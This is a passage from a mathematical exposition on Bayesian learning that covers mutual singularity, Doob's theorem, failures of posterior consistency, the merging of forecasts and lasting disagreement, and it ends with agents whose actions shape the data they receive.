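The class of coins of every bias satisfies the condition, even though it is uncountable, because $\varphi$ can return the long-run frequency of heads, which equals the bias with probability 1. The class of all deterministic sequences also satisfies it, because $\varphi$ can return the history itself. If we add the fair coin to this second class, it no longer satisfies the condition. To be right about every deterministic sequence, $\varphi$ must return the history itself on every history, so it can never return "fair coin".

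The condition also explains why identification with certainty requires infinite histories when the class is infinite. The events $\{\varphi=P\}$ for different candidates are disjoint and nonempty, so a finite number of possible histories allows only a finite number of candidates. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) notes this for finite state spaces.

Probabilists study this question using transition kernels, which are measurable rules that assign a probability measure to each parameter value. They call mutually singular measures orthogonal. *Orthogonal Transition Kernels* (Mauldin, Preiss and von Weizsacker, 1983) defines two properties stronger than pairwise singularity. A kernel is completely orthogonal if an estimator like $\varphi$ exists. It is orthogonality preserving if any two mutually singular priors over the parameter have mutually singular mixtures.

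To identify the parameter, a Bayesian needs only the orthogonality-preserving property, which is that mutually singular priors have mutually singular mixtures. Suppose the learner wants to know whether the parameter lies in some set $B$. The parts of the prior on $B$ and outside it are mutually singular, so under this property their mixtures are too. The theorem for two candidates then applies to those mixtures, and with prior probability 1, the posterior probability of $B$ tends to 1 if the parameter is in $B$ and to 0 if it is not. The random-or-deterministic class lacks this property, because certainty that the coin is fair and a uniform prior over deterministic sequences are mutually singular priors with the same mixture.

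Every completely orthogonal kernel is orthogonality preserving, but Mauldin and colleagues proved that the converse is false. Mauldin and von Weizsacker (1991), in *Some Orthogonality Preserving Kernels Which Are Not Completely Orthogonal*, constructed an explicit example by perturbing coin tosses, with a parameter between 0 and 1. No estimator in their model recovers every parameter value with certainty, but for any prior and any hypothesis about the parameter, there is a test that is right with probability 1. The test may depend on the prior, because it may be wrong about a set of values to which that prior gives probability 0. Weis (1984), in *A Characterization of Orthogonal Transition Kernels*, showed that a kernel is completely orthogonal exactly when mutually singular priors have mutually singular mixtures even if the priors are only finitely additive. Orthogonality preservation requires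 this only for countably additive priors, for which the probabilities of countably many disjoint events add up.

Burgess and Mauldin proved in *Conditional Distributions and Orthogonal Measures* that a kernel containing uncountably many pairwise singular measures also contains an uncountable family that is completely orthogonal, meaning that its members assign probability 1 to disjoint events. This family may be too small to help a learner. In *Two Examples Concerning a Theorem of Burgess and Mauldin*, Weis (1985) considered the kernel of the Radon transform, whose measures lie on planes in three-dimensional space. These measures are pairwise singular because two different planes meet at most in a line, which has no area, but no set of parameter values with positive Lebesgue measure (ordinary volume) gives a completely orthogonal family. A prior with a density over the parameter therefore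 assigns probability 0 to every family whose members a single estimator could tell apart.

For a fixed prior, Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008) state in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* that the posterior settles on the true parameter, for all parameters outside some set of prior probability 0, if and only if the candidates can be jointly separated. This means that, after discarding a set of parameters of prior probability 0, one can assign each remaining candidate an event that has probability 1 under it, so that the events are disjoint and fit together measurably. They note that most results on infinite sequences establish only pairwise singularity, and warn that the step to joint separation "can be formidable".

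### Doob's theorem

For independent observations from one fixed distribution, joint separation requires only mild assumptions. Doob used this in 1949 to outline a proof of a general theorem on Bayesian identification, and Miller (2018) gives the full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Each parameter $\theta$ has a distribution $P_\theta$ for a single observation. The theorem assumes that different parameters have different distributions, that $P_\theta(A)$ depends measurably on $\theta$ for every event $A$, and that parameters and observations come from well-behaved spaces such as the real numbers. Then there is a set $\Theta_1$ of parameters, with prior probability 1, such that if the true $\theta$ is in $\Theta_1$, the posterior probability of each neighbourhood of $\theta$ tends to 1 with probability 1.

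The proof first recovers the parameter from an infinite history. By the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of any event $A$ is $P_\theta(A)$ with probability 1. The probabilities of a countable collection of events are enough to determine the whole distribution, so the frequencies of these events determine $P_\theta$ and hence $\theta$. The difficult part is showing that the resulting function from histories to parameters is measurable, for which Miller uses a deep theorem of descriptive set theory.

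The second step uses the fact that, for any function $g$ of the parameter with a finite mean, the learner's posterior mean of $g(\theta)$ is a martingale. It converges to the expected value of $g(\theta)$ given the entire history, which is $g(\theta)$ itself because the history determines $\theta$. If $g$ is 1 on a region and 0 elsewhere, its posterior mean is the posterior probability of the region, which therefore converges to 1 if $\theta$ is in the region and to 0 otherwise. Countably many regions are enough to approximate every neighbourhood, so the exceptions for all of them together still have prior probability 0.

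Neither independence nor an unlimited number of observations is enough if the distributions keep changing. Choi and Ramamoorthi consider observations $Y_i=\beta x_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the $x_i$ are known numbers, the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are standard normal and the learner wants to find $\beta$. If the squares of the $x_i$ have a finite sum, the measures for different values of $\beta$ are mutually absolutely continuous, and Doob's conclusion fails. For instance, if $x_i=1/i$ and the prior for $\beta$ is standard normal, the posterior variance is

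$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\le n}1/i^2},$$

which never falls below about 0.38. Infinitely many observations reduce the learner's standard deviation only from 1 to about 0.61. Choi and Ramamoorthi also prove a positive result for lines with an unknown intercept and slope. If infinitely many of the $x_i$ lie above some positive number $\epsilon$ and infinitely many lie below $-\epsilon$, a learner can identify the line and the error distribution together, apart from a set of prior probability 0. They assume that the errors are independent draws from a symmetric density that is continuous and positive at 0.

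### How large the exceptional set can be

Doob's theorem excludes a set of parameters with prior probability 0, and this set may contain nearly all parameters. Miller gives the extreme case of a learner who puts all the prior on a single value. The theorem still holds, but the learner can identify only that value. Miller attributes this problem to badly chosen priors. If the parameter has finitely many dimensions and the prior density is positive everywhere, the excluded set has Lebesgue measure 0. He concedes that the theorem cannot show whether any particular parameter is in the excluded set.

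Giving each exceptional parameter positive prior probability removes it from the exceptional set, since a value with positive probability cannot belong to a set of probability 0. But *On consistency and null sets in Bayes estimation* (1963), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, shows that this may create a new exceptional set larger than the old one, even when the original set was finite. Positive weight doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Choi and Ramamoorthi start from a prior whose posterior fails to concentrate near the true density, and then move half of the prior weight onto that density. The posterior then concentrates, but more slowly than exponentially.

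The exceptions can include distributions that the learner seems to have allowed for. David Freedman gave such an example with integer-valued observations in the early 1960s. In a simple construction of this kind, each observation is the number of tosses a fair coin needs to produce its first head, so the value $k$ has probability $2^{-k}$ and the average is 2. The learner gives half the prior to a false candidate $q$, in which the coin lands heads with probability 1/4 and the average is 4. The other half goes to candidates $p_m$ that match the true distribution except that they exclude values above $m$. Their weights are proportional to $e^{-4^m}$.

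Every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability, because $p_m$ is within total variation distance $2^{-m}$ of it. But each $p_m$ is ruled out once a wait longer than $m$ occurs. After 1,000 observations the longest wait is typically about 10. The likelihood ratio of a remaining $p_m$ to $q$ is then around $e^{288}$, but the prior weight of $p_{10}$ is below $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. As $n$ grows, this ratio increases like $e^{0.29n}$, while the prior weight of the remaining $p_m$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-n^2}$, so the posterior of $q$ tends to 1. The learner becomes certain that the average wait is 4, although the recorded average tends to 2.

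This failure is possible because closeness in total variation places no limit on how badly a candidate explains rare observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does measure this:

$$K(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average amount by which one observation from $p$ raises the log-likelihood of $p$ over that of $q$. In the example with biases 0.6 and 0.5 it was 0.0201. The divergence from the truth to any $p_m$ is infinite, because the truth allows waits that $p_m$ excludes. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that, for independent observations from one distribution, the posterior concentrates around the truth in the topology of weak convergence if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior gives positive probability to the set of candidates whose divergence from the truth is less than $\varepsilon$. When an observation has finitely many possible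 values, any prior that gives positive probability to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth meets this condition. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the posterior therefore concentrates around the true bias, whatever it is.

Freedman proved in 1965 that, with infinitely many possible values, exceptions are common in a topological sense, because the pairs of a truth and a prior for which the posterior converges to the truth form a meagre set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses it. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), Diaconis and Freedman found failures in the more ordinary problem of estimating one real number from measurements whose error distribution is also unknown. As Choi and Ramamoorthi recount, Diaconis and Freedman recommended studying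 natural priors to see where each one succeeds, rather than searching for a prior that succeeds everywhere.

Many statisticians concluded from these examples that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many parameters. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) rejects this conclusion and argues that the examples show only that a condition is missing. Doob's guarantee may satisfy a Bayesian, but a frequentist, who asks how a method performs under each possible truth, has to restrict the prior further. This argument fits the waiting-time example, where the weights $e^{-4^m}$ cause the failure and weights proportional to $2^{-m}$ would prevent it.

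### Belot's charge of immodesty

Philosophers have asked whether a guarantee with prior probability 1 is a virtue. According to Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), the complaint that theorems giving such guarantees describe only what Bayesians believe about their own future opinions goes back to Clark Glymour and John Earman. In 2013, Gordon Belot developed this into a stronger objection, which Zaffora Blando reconstructs in *Pride and Probability* (2024). Belot argues that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed even at tasks where they would fail on most possible histories, in a topological sense of "most".

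Belot's argument concerns hypotheses such as "from some point on, every toss is tails". No finite record of tosses can establish or refute this hypothesis, so Belot considers it reasonable to have an open-minded prior, under which any record has some continuation that would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least one half and another that would bring it below one half. One such prior puts half its weight on a fair coin and divides the other half among the sequences that satisfy the hypothesis. There are only countably many of these sequences, so each can have positive weight.

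A history can consist of tails until the learner is 90 per cent sure of the hypothesis, then of irregular tosses until the learner is 90 per cent sure that it is false, then of tails again, and so on, so that the learner's probability never settles. Each phase can follow any finite record, so for every $n$ the histories with at least $n$ such swings form a dense open set. The histories with only finitely many swings are therefore meagre, or topologically negligible, yet the learner gives probability 0 to the histories with infinitely many. Belot concludes that the Bayesian account of rationality requires a kind of arrogance.

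Brian Skyrms had already answered a simpler version of the worry in 1984. If someone asks a Bayesian why the actual history should not lie in the set of probability 0, the Bayesian can reply that this probability is their own degree of belief. Simon Huttegger objects to the topological standard because topology describes closeness and limits, and he sees no reason why it should constrain degrees of belief.

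A standard fact about coins supports Huttegger. The histories in which the frequency of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. If certainty about a meagre set were arrogant, it would be arrogant to expect a fair coin to obey the law of large numbers. The charge also applies to the open-minded learner, who fails on topologically most histories, rather than to the dogmatic learner, who succeeds on most of them. The dogmatic learner is sure that the coin is fair and so always gives "tails from some point on" probability 0. This is wrong only for the countably many sequences that do end in all tails, and a countable set of sequences is meagre.

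Other replies change the Bayesian framework. Huttegger proposes a formalism that treats events as the same if only infinitely many observations could tell them apart. Brian Weatherson recommends imprecise probabilities, while Adam Elga and Nielsen and Stewart suggest dropping countable additivity. The proof for countable classes relies on countable additivity to conclude that all the separating events occur together, so a learner who drops it can consistently doubt that they will eventually succeed.

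Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks how widely the objection applies. The objection does not arise for continuous quantities, which finite data determine to any desired accuracy. If the prior gives every finite record positive probability, estimates of such a quantity converge to the truth on every history. She identifies several wider classes of problems in which success is topologically typical, but proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which success is not typical.

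Nielsen finds that a learner's whole posterior distribution is sure to converge without exception only if the prior probabilities of the records the learner receives stay above some fixed positive number. To guarantee this in advance, the learner would have to give every possible event at least some fixed positive probability. That is impossible for infinite coin tossing, which has infinitely many disjoint events, because a minimum of 0.01, for example, would allow at most 100 of them. Nielsen expects many people to find the requirement unacceptable.

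Skyrms's answer depends on the prior accurately stating the learner's beliefs. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild doubts that this is possible for priors over all distributions on the real line. Nobody has precise beliefs about such a space, and statisticians choose their priors partly for ease of computation. If a set has prior probability 0 only as a side effect of such a choice, the learner has no belief that justifies dismissing it. The theorem for countable classes avoids this problem because it holds under each candidate separately. If the true environment has positive weight and is singular to every other candidate, the learner identifies it with probability 1 under the true environment, whether or not the weights express anyone's beliefs.

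## Predicting when the truth is singular to the learner's prior

A learner who gives the true environment no weight may still forecast the data well. Let $P$ be the true measure, $\xi$ the prior mixture and $h_n$ the record of the first $n$ observations. The learner's error after $n$ observations is the total variation distance between the true forecast of the future and the learner's,

$$d_n=\sup_A\big|P(A\mid h_n)-\xi(A\mid h_n)\big|,$$

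where $A$ ranges over all events, including those that no finite record can settle. Strong merging means that $d_n$ tends to 0 with $P$-probability 1.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and its converse

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if $P\ll\xi$, the learner's forecasts merge strongly with the truth. The proof, which QuantEcon gives in full, follows the ratio

$$Y_n=\frac{P(h_n)}{\xi(h_n)}.$$

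This is the likelihood ratio of the truth to the learner's forecast, and it measures how far someone who knew the truth would have outpredicted the learner so far. Under $\xi$ it is a martingale, and if $P\ll\xi$ it converges to a limit $Y$, the density of $P$ with respect to $\xi$. After the record $h_n$, the density of the true forecast with respect to the learner's is $Y/Y_n$, which gives

$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\,|Y-Y_n|\;\big|\;h_n\big]}{2Y_n}.$$

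The denominator tends to $2Y$, which is positive with $P$-probability 1 because $P(Y=0)=\int_{\{Y=0\}}Y\,d\xi=0$. The numerator is the movement the learner still expects in the ratio. If $Y$ is bounded, the numerator tends to 0, because $Y$ is determined by the full sequence of data and forecasts of such a bounded quantity converge to it. If $Y$ is unbounded, we can cap it at $M$. The part above the cap adds at most $2\max(Y-M,0)$ in the limit, which tends to 0 as $M$ grows. So once the ratio has almost stopped moving, the learner's probabilities are almost correct for every future event, however distant.

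Suppose the learner gives half the prior to a coin bias of 0.5 and half to 0.6, and 0.6 is true. The two candidates' distributions over future tosses are mutually singular after every record, so $d_n$ equals the posterior probability of the false candidate. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it is about 0.12.

The distance between the two measures can rise before it falls to 0. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible histories. One measure gives each history probability 0.2, and the other gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The first observation shows whether the history is one of the first two, and the second reveals which history it is. The distance starts at 0.2. After the first observation, its expected value is 0.30 under the first measure and 0.23 under the second. After the second observation, the distance is 0.

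Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse in 1994 for learners who satisfy local absolute continuity. Suppose that $\xi(A)=0$ but $P(A)>0$ for some event $A$. The learner's probability for $A$ stays at 0, but on almost every history in $A$ the true conditional probability of $A$ tends to 1, so $d_n$ also tends to 1. The probability that the learner fails to merge is therefore at least $P(A)$.

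When only part of $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi$, the distance $d_n$ tends to 0 on the histories that belong to that part and to 1 on the others. An example is the earlier coin, which has bias 0.6 until tails take the lead and is fair from then on, paired with a learner who is certain that the bias is always 0.6. The distance tends to 0 if tails never take the lead, and otherwise is 1 from the toss that puts them ahead. If all of $P$ is singular to $\xi$, the distance is always 1.

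### Weaker targets

Strong merging requires accurate probabilities even for events that no finite number of observations can settle, such as "the frequency of heads tends to 0.7". Weak merging requires only that the forecast for the next observation converges to the true probabilities, which implies the same for any fixed number of future observations. Almost weak merging, which Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky introduced in 1996, requires only that the average error of these forecasts tends to 0, so large errors may recur forever if they become rare enough. The growth of $Y_n$ determines which kind of merging the learner achieves.

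| Target | What has to converge | Sufficient condition, with $P$-probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong merging | Forecasts of all future events | $Y_n$ tends to a finite limit |
| Weak merging | The forecast of the next observation | $Y_{n+1}/Y_n$ tends to 1 |
| Almost weak merging | The forecast of the next observation, at all but a vanishing share of times | $\frac1n\ln Y_n$ tends to 0 |

The first condition is equivalent to absolute continuity. In the second, $Y_{n+1}/Y_n$ is the true probability of the observation that occurs, divided by the learner's probability for it. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the second condition is sufficient for weak merging and nearly necessary, since weak merging implies that this ratio tends to 1 in probability.

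The argument for the third condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one-step forecast to the learner's, which equals the expected logarithm of the next factor given the record so far. If $\ln Y_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the average divergence per observation tends to 0. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation distance between two forecasts is at most half their divergence, so the average error also tends to 0.

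A learner can reach the third target without reaching the second. Suppose that a coin always lands heads, and that the learner gives even odds on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on but is sure of heads on every other toss. In a million tosses the learner makes only 20 bad forecasts, and $Y_n$ grows to $2^{20}$, or about a million, which is slow enough for almost weak merging. But weak merging fails, because the bad forecasts never stop and each is wrong by one half.

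### Laplace's rule

Suppose the true bias is 0.7 and the learner has a uniform prior over all biases. This prior leads to Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is $701/1002\approx0.6996$. The forecast tends to 0.7, so the factors $Y_{n+1}/Y_n$ tend to 1 and the learner merges weakly with the truth.

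The truth is still singular to the prior mixture, because the learner always gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency of heads tends to 0.7, so $d_n$ stays at 1. The singularity also shows up in $Y_n$, which grows without limit, roughly like $\sqrt n$ and so far more slowly than an exponential. $Y_n$ is about 28 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and about 870 after 700,000 heads in a million.

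The gap also appears in forecasts over long but finite stretches. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the learner's posterior for the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.0145. The true probability that the frequency over the next million tosses lies between 0.699 and 0.701 is about 97 per cent, but the learner gives it only about 5.5 per cent, because a small uncertainty about the bias matters greatly over so many tosses. With more data the learner becomes accurate about this event, but there is always a longer stretch for which their forecast is just as wrong. Singularity to the prior therefore rules out strong merging but is compatible with accurate forecasts over any fixed horizon.

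Another prior could give the bias 0.7 positive weight, and the learner would then merge strongly with that coin. No single prior achieves this for every bias. To merge strongly with a coin of bias $b$, the learner must give positive probability to the event that the frequency tends to $b$. There are uncountably many of these events and no two can occur together, so at most countably many can have positive probability.

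Two such learners can merge with each other even though neither merges strongly with the truth. In QuantEcon's simulation of the sceptic and the optimist, the coin has bias 0.65, and the distance between the learners' forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply here because the coin's measure is singular to both priors. QuantEcon instead derives the agreement from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same normal distribution. Both learners stay at distance 1 from the truth, so agreement about the whole future is not evidence that either forecast is right.

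The two learners can also take a long time to agree. QuantEcon draws 80 biases from the sceptic's prior and follows each coin for 2,000 tosses. The average distance between the learners is 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. The distance falls most slowly for coins with a bias below 0.004, because the optimist's density is almost 0 there.

### A prior that leaves out the right coin

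Next-toss forecasts fail when the prior contains nothing close to the truth. Suppose that the true bias is 0.7 and that the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.9, with equal weights. Both candidates miss the truth by 0.2, but the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth to them differ:

$$K(0.7,0.5)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.5}\approx0.082,$$

$$K(0.7,0.9)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.9}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.1}\approx0.154.$$

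On average, each toss raises the log-odds in favour of 0.5 by the difference, about 0.071. A head multiplies the odds for 0.9 by 1.8, while a tail multiplies the odds for 0.5 by 5, and 30 per cent of tosses are tails. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 1,260 to 1 for bias 0.5. The posterior settles on 0.5, and the forecast for the next toss stays wrong by 0.2. Over the same 100 tosses, $Y_n$ reaches about 7,500, and it keeps growing exponentially, so the learner does not achieve even almost weak merging.

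The learner becomes certain of a false candidate, and nothing in the posterior indicates the error. The two divergences are equal when the true bias is $\ln5/\ln9\approx0.732$. The posterior settles on 0.5 if the true bias is below this value and on 0.9 if it is above. At exactly this value, the log-odds follow a random walk without drift, so the learner becomes nearly certain of each candidate in turn, infinitely often.

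The candidate closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence may be the worse one to act on. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.50 on tails is worth 0.25 per toss at the true bias, but the learner ends up valuing it at $-0.25$ and turns it down. Someone who believed the rejected candidate, 0.9, would accept the bet.

QuantEcon describes one way such a prior can arise. The learner knows the two probability distributions nature may draw from but believes that nature chose one of them once at the start, when in fact it chooses again before every draw. If the distributions are two coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 of heads, and nature picks each with equal probability, every toss has probability 0.7 of heads. Because the learner is wrong about how often nature chooses, its forecasts are certain to be bad.

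### Whether singularity is typical

Economists often treat absolute continuity as a mild technical condition. Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico criticize this practice in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, arguing that beliefs typically fail to merge. The meaning of this claim depends on how they define a typical prior.

They describe a prior by its branch probabilities, one for each finite record, which give the probability of each next observation after that record. Every system of branch probabilities corresponds to exactly one probability measure on infinite histories. A "random" prior comes from a probability measure over all such systems, which they call the meta-measure. Along any fixed history, the branch probabilities of a randomly drawn prior form a sequence of random numbers $z_1,z_2,\ldots$. The first theorem requires this sequence to satisfy at least one of two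 conditions on every history:

- The numbers do not bunch together. For small $\varepsilon$, infinitely many of the $z_n$ have only a small probability of falling within $\varepsilon$ of any single value.
- The numbers $z_n$ become almost independent of numbers much earlier in the sequence (a property called mixing), and their variance does not tend to 0.

Then, whatever the true measure is, a randomly drawn prior is almost surely singular to it, and its forecasts have probability 0 of merging even weakly with the truth. A second theorem gives the same result for two priors drawn independently from the population.

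The proof uses the ratio of the random prior to the truth. Under either condition, the random branch probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 0 on any given history. If the ratio had a positive limit, successive values would differ by a factor approaching 1, and the branch probabilities would converge. So the limit is 0 with probability 1 under the truth, which means the two measures are mutually singular.

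Miller and Sanchirico give two examples of such populations. In the first, every member is certain that the tosses are independent with some particular bias, and the biases are spread uniformly over the population. Each branch probability is therefore also uniformly distributed, so the members' probabilities do not cluster. No member ever learns, and the chance of drawing one who holds the true bias is 0. In the second example, a member's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a separate fair draw after every finite record. Even if the true measure is also of this type, the member is wrong by 1/3 about half the time.

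Real learners differ from both populations. A person who has seen 99 heads in 100 tosses will expect something similar after 100 heads in 101, whereas members of the second population have unrelated opinions after these two records. Suppose instead that everyone in the population has a Beta prior, the family to which the sceptic and the optimist belong. A member with parameters $a$ and $b$ gives heads the probability

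$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. This approaches $k/n$ whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, so along every history the forecasts of different members bunch together and their variance tends to 0. Both conditions fail, and any two members' priors are mutually absolutely continuous. The theorems thus exclude populations whose members learn from data in a common way.

This reply rebuts the claim that actual people are bound to disagree, but making it means conceding Miller and Sanchirico's main point that Bayesian updating alone places almost no restriction on forecasts. Any convergence therefore has to come from substantive assumptions about beliefs, and they want economists to justify these assumptions with evidence about how people learn, ideally from experiments. They acknowledge that some restriction on the meta-measure is necessary, since two draws from a population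 with only one prior would agree at once.

A shared structure also ensures only that learners come to agree with each other, not that their forecasts are accurate. If a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts will both tend to 0.5. The true probability of heads on each toss is 0 or 1, so their errors tend to one half.

### Lasting disagreement

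When two learners have mutually singular priors, one is certain that some event occurs and the other is certain that it does not. They remain this way after seeing any record that both consider possible. QuantEcon gives the example of two people, one certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and the other certain that it is 0.75. Their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1.

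Two learners with mutually singular priors can still make nearly identical predictions. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair and the other is certain that toss $k$ has bias $0.5+1/(4\sqrt k)$. Their beliefs about the infinite sequence are mutually singular and remain so however many tosses they observe, but by toss 10,000 their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.0025, and the difference continues to shrink.

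Learners can also disagree forever when their priors over the data are mutually absolutely continuous. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, study two people who see the same endless series of signals about an unknown state but are unsure how reliable the signals are. Suppose the signals are reports for or against some claim, and 70 per cent support it. No amount of data can distinguish between the claim being true with reports that are right 70 per cent of the time and the claim being false with reports that are right 30 per cent of the time.

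Each person's final belief depends on their prior. Suppose that both people give the reliability $p$ the density $\tfrac12+p$, whether the claim is true or false, and that 70 per cent of reports support the claim. Then $p$ is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The density is 1.2 at 0.7 and 0.8 at 0.3, so even infinitely many reports multiply the odds on the claim by only 1.5. Someone who starts at 0.8 ends at about 0.86, and someone who starts at 0.3 ends at about 0.39. Both come to expect that 70 per cent of future reports will support the claim, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if both people give positive density to every level of reliability, each is certain in advance that they will never agree about whether the claim is true. If both are certain that signals are right more than half the time, they do come to agree.

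Disagreement of this kind can grow. In an example from *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026), two people are unsure which policy is best on each of two issues. On each issue, one initially assigns probability 5/8 to the more liberal policy being best, and the other assigns 3/8. Both then learn that the best policies are either liberal on both issues or conservative on both, but not which. The first person's probability for the liberal policy rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the second person's falls to 1/4. Danenberg shows that such a divergence can persist after infinitely many public signals, but only if the signals leave some other state indistinguishable from the true one.

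In both models, the learners agree about future data but disagree about what produces them. More observations of the same type don't resolve this disagreement, which requires a different type of evidence. Learners with singular priors disagree about the data themselves, even if only about the infinite sequence. More observations don't resolve that disagreement either, but wider priors over the data can.

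### Beliefs that are only finitely additive

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes countable additivity, which Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference do not require. *Merging and testing opinions* gives an example in which a belief satisfies Savage's axioms and the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to it, but the two never merge. Suppose a machine prints a 1 at step $k$ with probability $1-2^{-k}$ and otherwise prints a 0. It is certain to print infinitely many 1s.

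The learner gives probability one half to this true account and one half to the possibility that the machine will break at some step and print only 0s from then on. The learner spreads the second half evenly over all possible steps, so breaking at any particular step has probability 0, although breaking at some step has probability one half. This prior is finitely additive but not countably additive.

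The learner gives probability 0 to a breakdown before any particular date, so a million steps without a breakdown are no evidence against a later one. The learner's probability for "there will be infinitely many 1s" stays at one half after every finite record, while the true probability is 1. Yet the learner gives every finite record exactly its true probability, so the learner's forecast for the next symbol always matches the true probability.

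*Merging and testing opinions* also characterises the beliefs for which the theorem still holds. A belief merges with every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when one cannot write it as a mixture of two different measures that agree on every finite record. The learner's belief about the machine is such a mixture. All countably additive beliefs pass this test, because their probabilities for finite records determine the rest, and so do some beliefs that are only finitely additive. (For such beliefs, absolute continuity means that the truth gives vanishing probability to any sequence of events whose probability vanishes for the learner.)

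So if we drop countable additivity, as some philosophers suggest in reply to Belot, compatible opinions may never converge. The paper finds that dropping it also causes a problem when forecasters may lie. If experts may announce any belief that satisfies Savage's axioms, then for every test that honest experts are likely to pass, an ignorant expert has a strategy that is nearly as likely to pass, whatever the data. If experts may announce only beliefs that merge with every compatible truth, some test avoids this problem.

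### The histories on which forecasts merge

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees merging with probability 1, but does not identify the histories on which it happens. In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando identify these histories for a form of weak merging. The measures they consider are defined on binary sequences, can be computed to any accuracy, and give every finite record positive probability.

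Their answer uses Martin-Löf randomness, which makes precise the idea that a history looks typical of a measure. A test is a computable sequence of events $U_1,U_2,\ldots$, where each $U_n$ has probability at most $2^{-n}$ under $P$ and a computer can list the finite records that put a history in $U_n$. A history fails the test if it belongs to every $U_n$, and it is Martin-Löf random for $P$ if it passes every test. For a fair coin, a history in which the frequency of heads tends to 0.6 is not random. The set of random histories has probability 1, because there are only countably many tests and each rejects a set of probability 0.

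The theorem compares $P$ with every computable forecaster $\xi$ for which the expected value of $\ln Y_n$ under $P$ stays below some finite bound. This condition implies $P\ll\xi$. A history is Martin-Löf random for $P$ if and only if, for each of these forecasters, the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true and the forecast probabilities of the next symbol have a finite sum along that history. When the sum is finite, the divergences tend to 0, so the forecasts merge weakly. If only forecasters whose least bound is a computable number are considered, the same statement characterises Schnorr randomness, a weaker notion in which the probabilities of the test events must be computable.

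If the truth is a fair coin and the learner splits its prior equally between biases 0.5 and 0.6, the expected value of $\ln Y_n$ never exceeds $\ln 2$, so the theorem applies. The learner's forecast tends to 0.5 on every random history. On a history where the frequency of heads tends to 0.6, the forecast also tends to 0.6, and the divergences have an infinite sum.

The proof uses the fact that the divergence at each step is the expected increase in $\ln Y_n$, given the record so far. Vladimir Vovk had proved a related result for two computable measures in 1987. A history that is Martin-Löf random for one measure is also random for the other exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their one-step forecasts have a finite sum along that history. This is a version of the Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev criterion for individual histories.

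The new theorem does not cover Laplace's rule. For a coin of bias 0.7, the expected value of $\ln Y_n$ grows without bound, like $\tfrac12\ln n$, yet the forecasts still merge weakly with the truth. A bounded expected value is therefore sufficient for weak merging but not necessary.

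## Learning environments when the data depend on the agent's actions

Unlike the passive learner considered so far, an agent that acts influences which data it receives, so its policy helps determine whether two environments are mutually singular. For example, a good environment and a bad one might offer the same two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing. The risky action irreversibly fixes every reward from then on at 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one.

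### One pair of environments under several policies

If the policy always takes the safe action, both environments give a reward of 0.5 in every round, so the two history measures are identical. If the policy takes the risky action in the first round, the first reward is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the measures are mutually singular.

Random exploration can give either result or something in between. Suppose that in round $k$, an agent that has not yet taken the risky action takes it with probability $1/(k+1)$. The probability that it does not take the action in the first $n$ rounds is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to 0, so the history measures are mutually singular. If the probability in round $k$ is instead $1/(k+1)^2$, the probability that the agent never takes the action is $1/2$. The two history measures then coincide on the histories without the risky action and are mutually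 singular on the rest.

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under its prior mixture. Suppose it gives the good environment a prior probability of 0.4. Always taking the safe action has an expected value of 0.5, and taking the risky action has an expected value of $0.4\times1+0.6\times0=0.4$, so the agent takes the safe action. Both environments assign probability 1 to the resulting reward of 0.5, so the posterior stays at 0.4 and the agent faces the same choice in the next round. It therefore never takes the risky action or finds out which environment it is in, and if it is in the good one, it always earns half of what it could.

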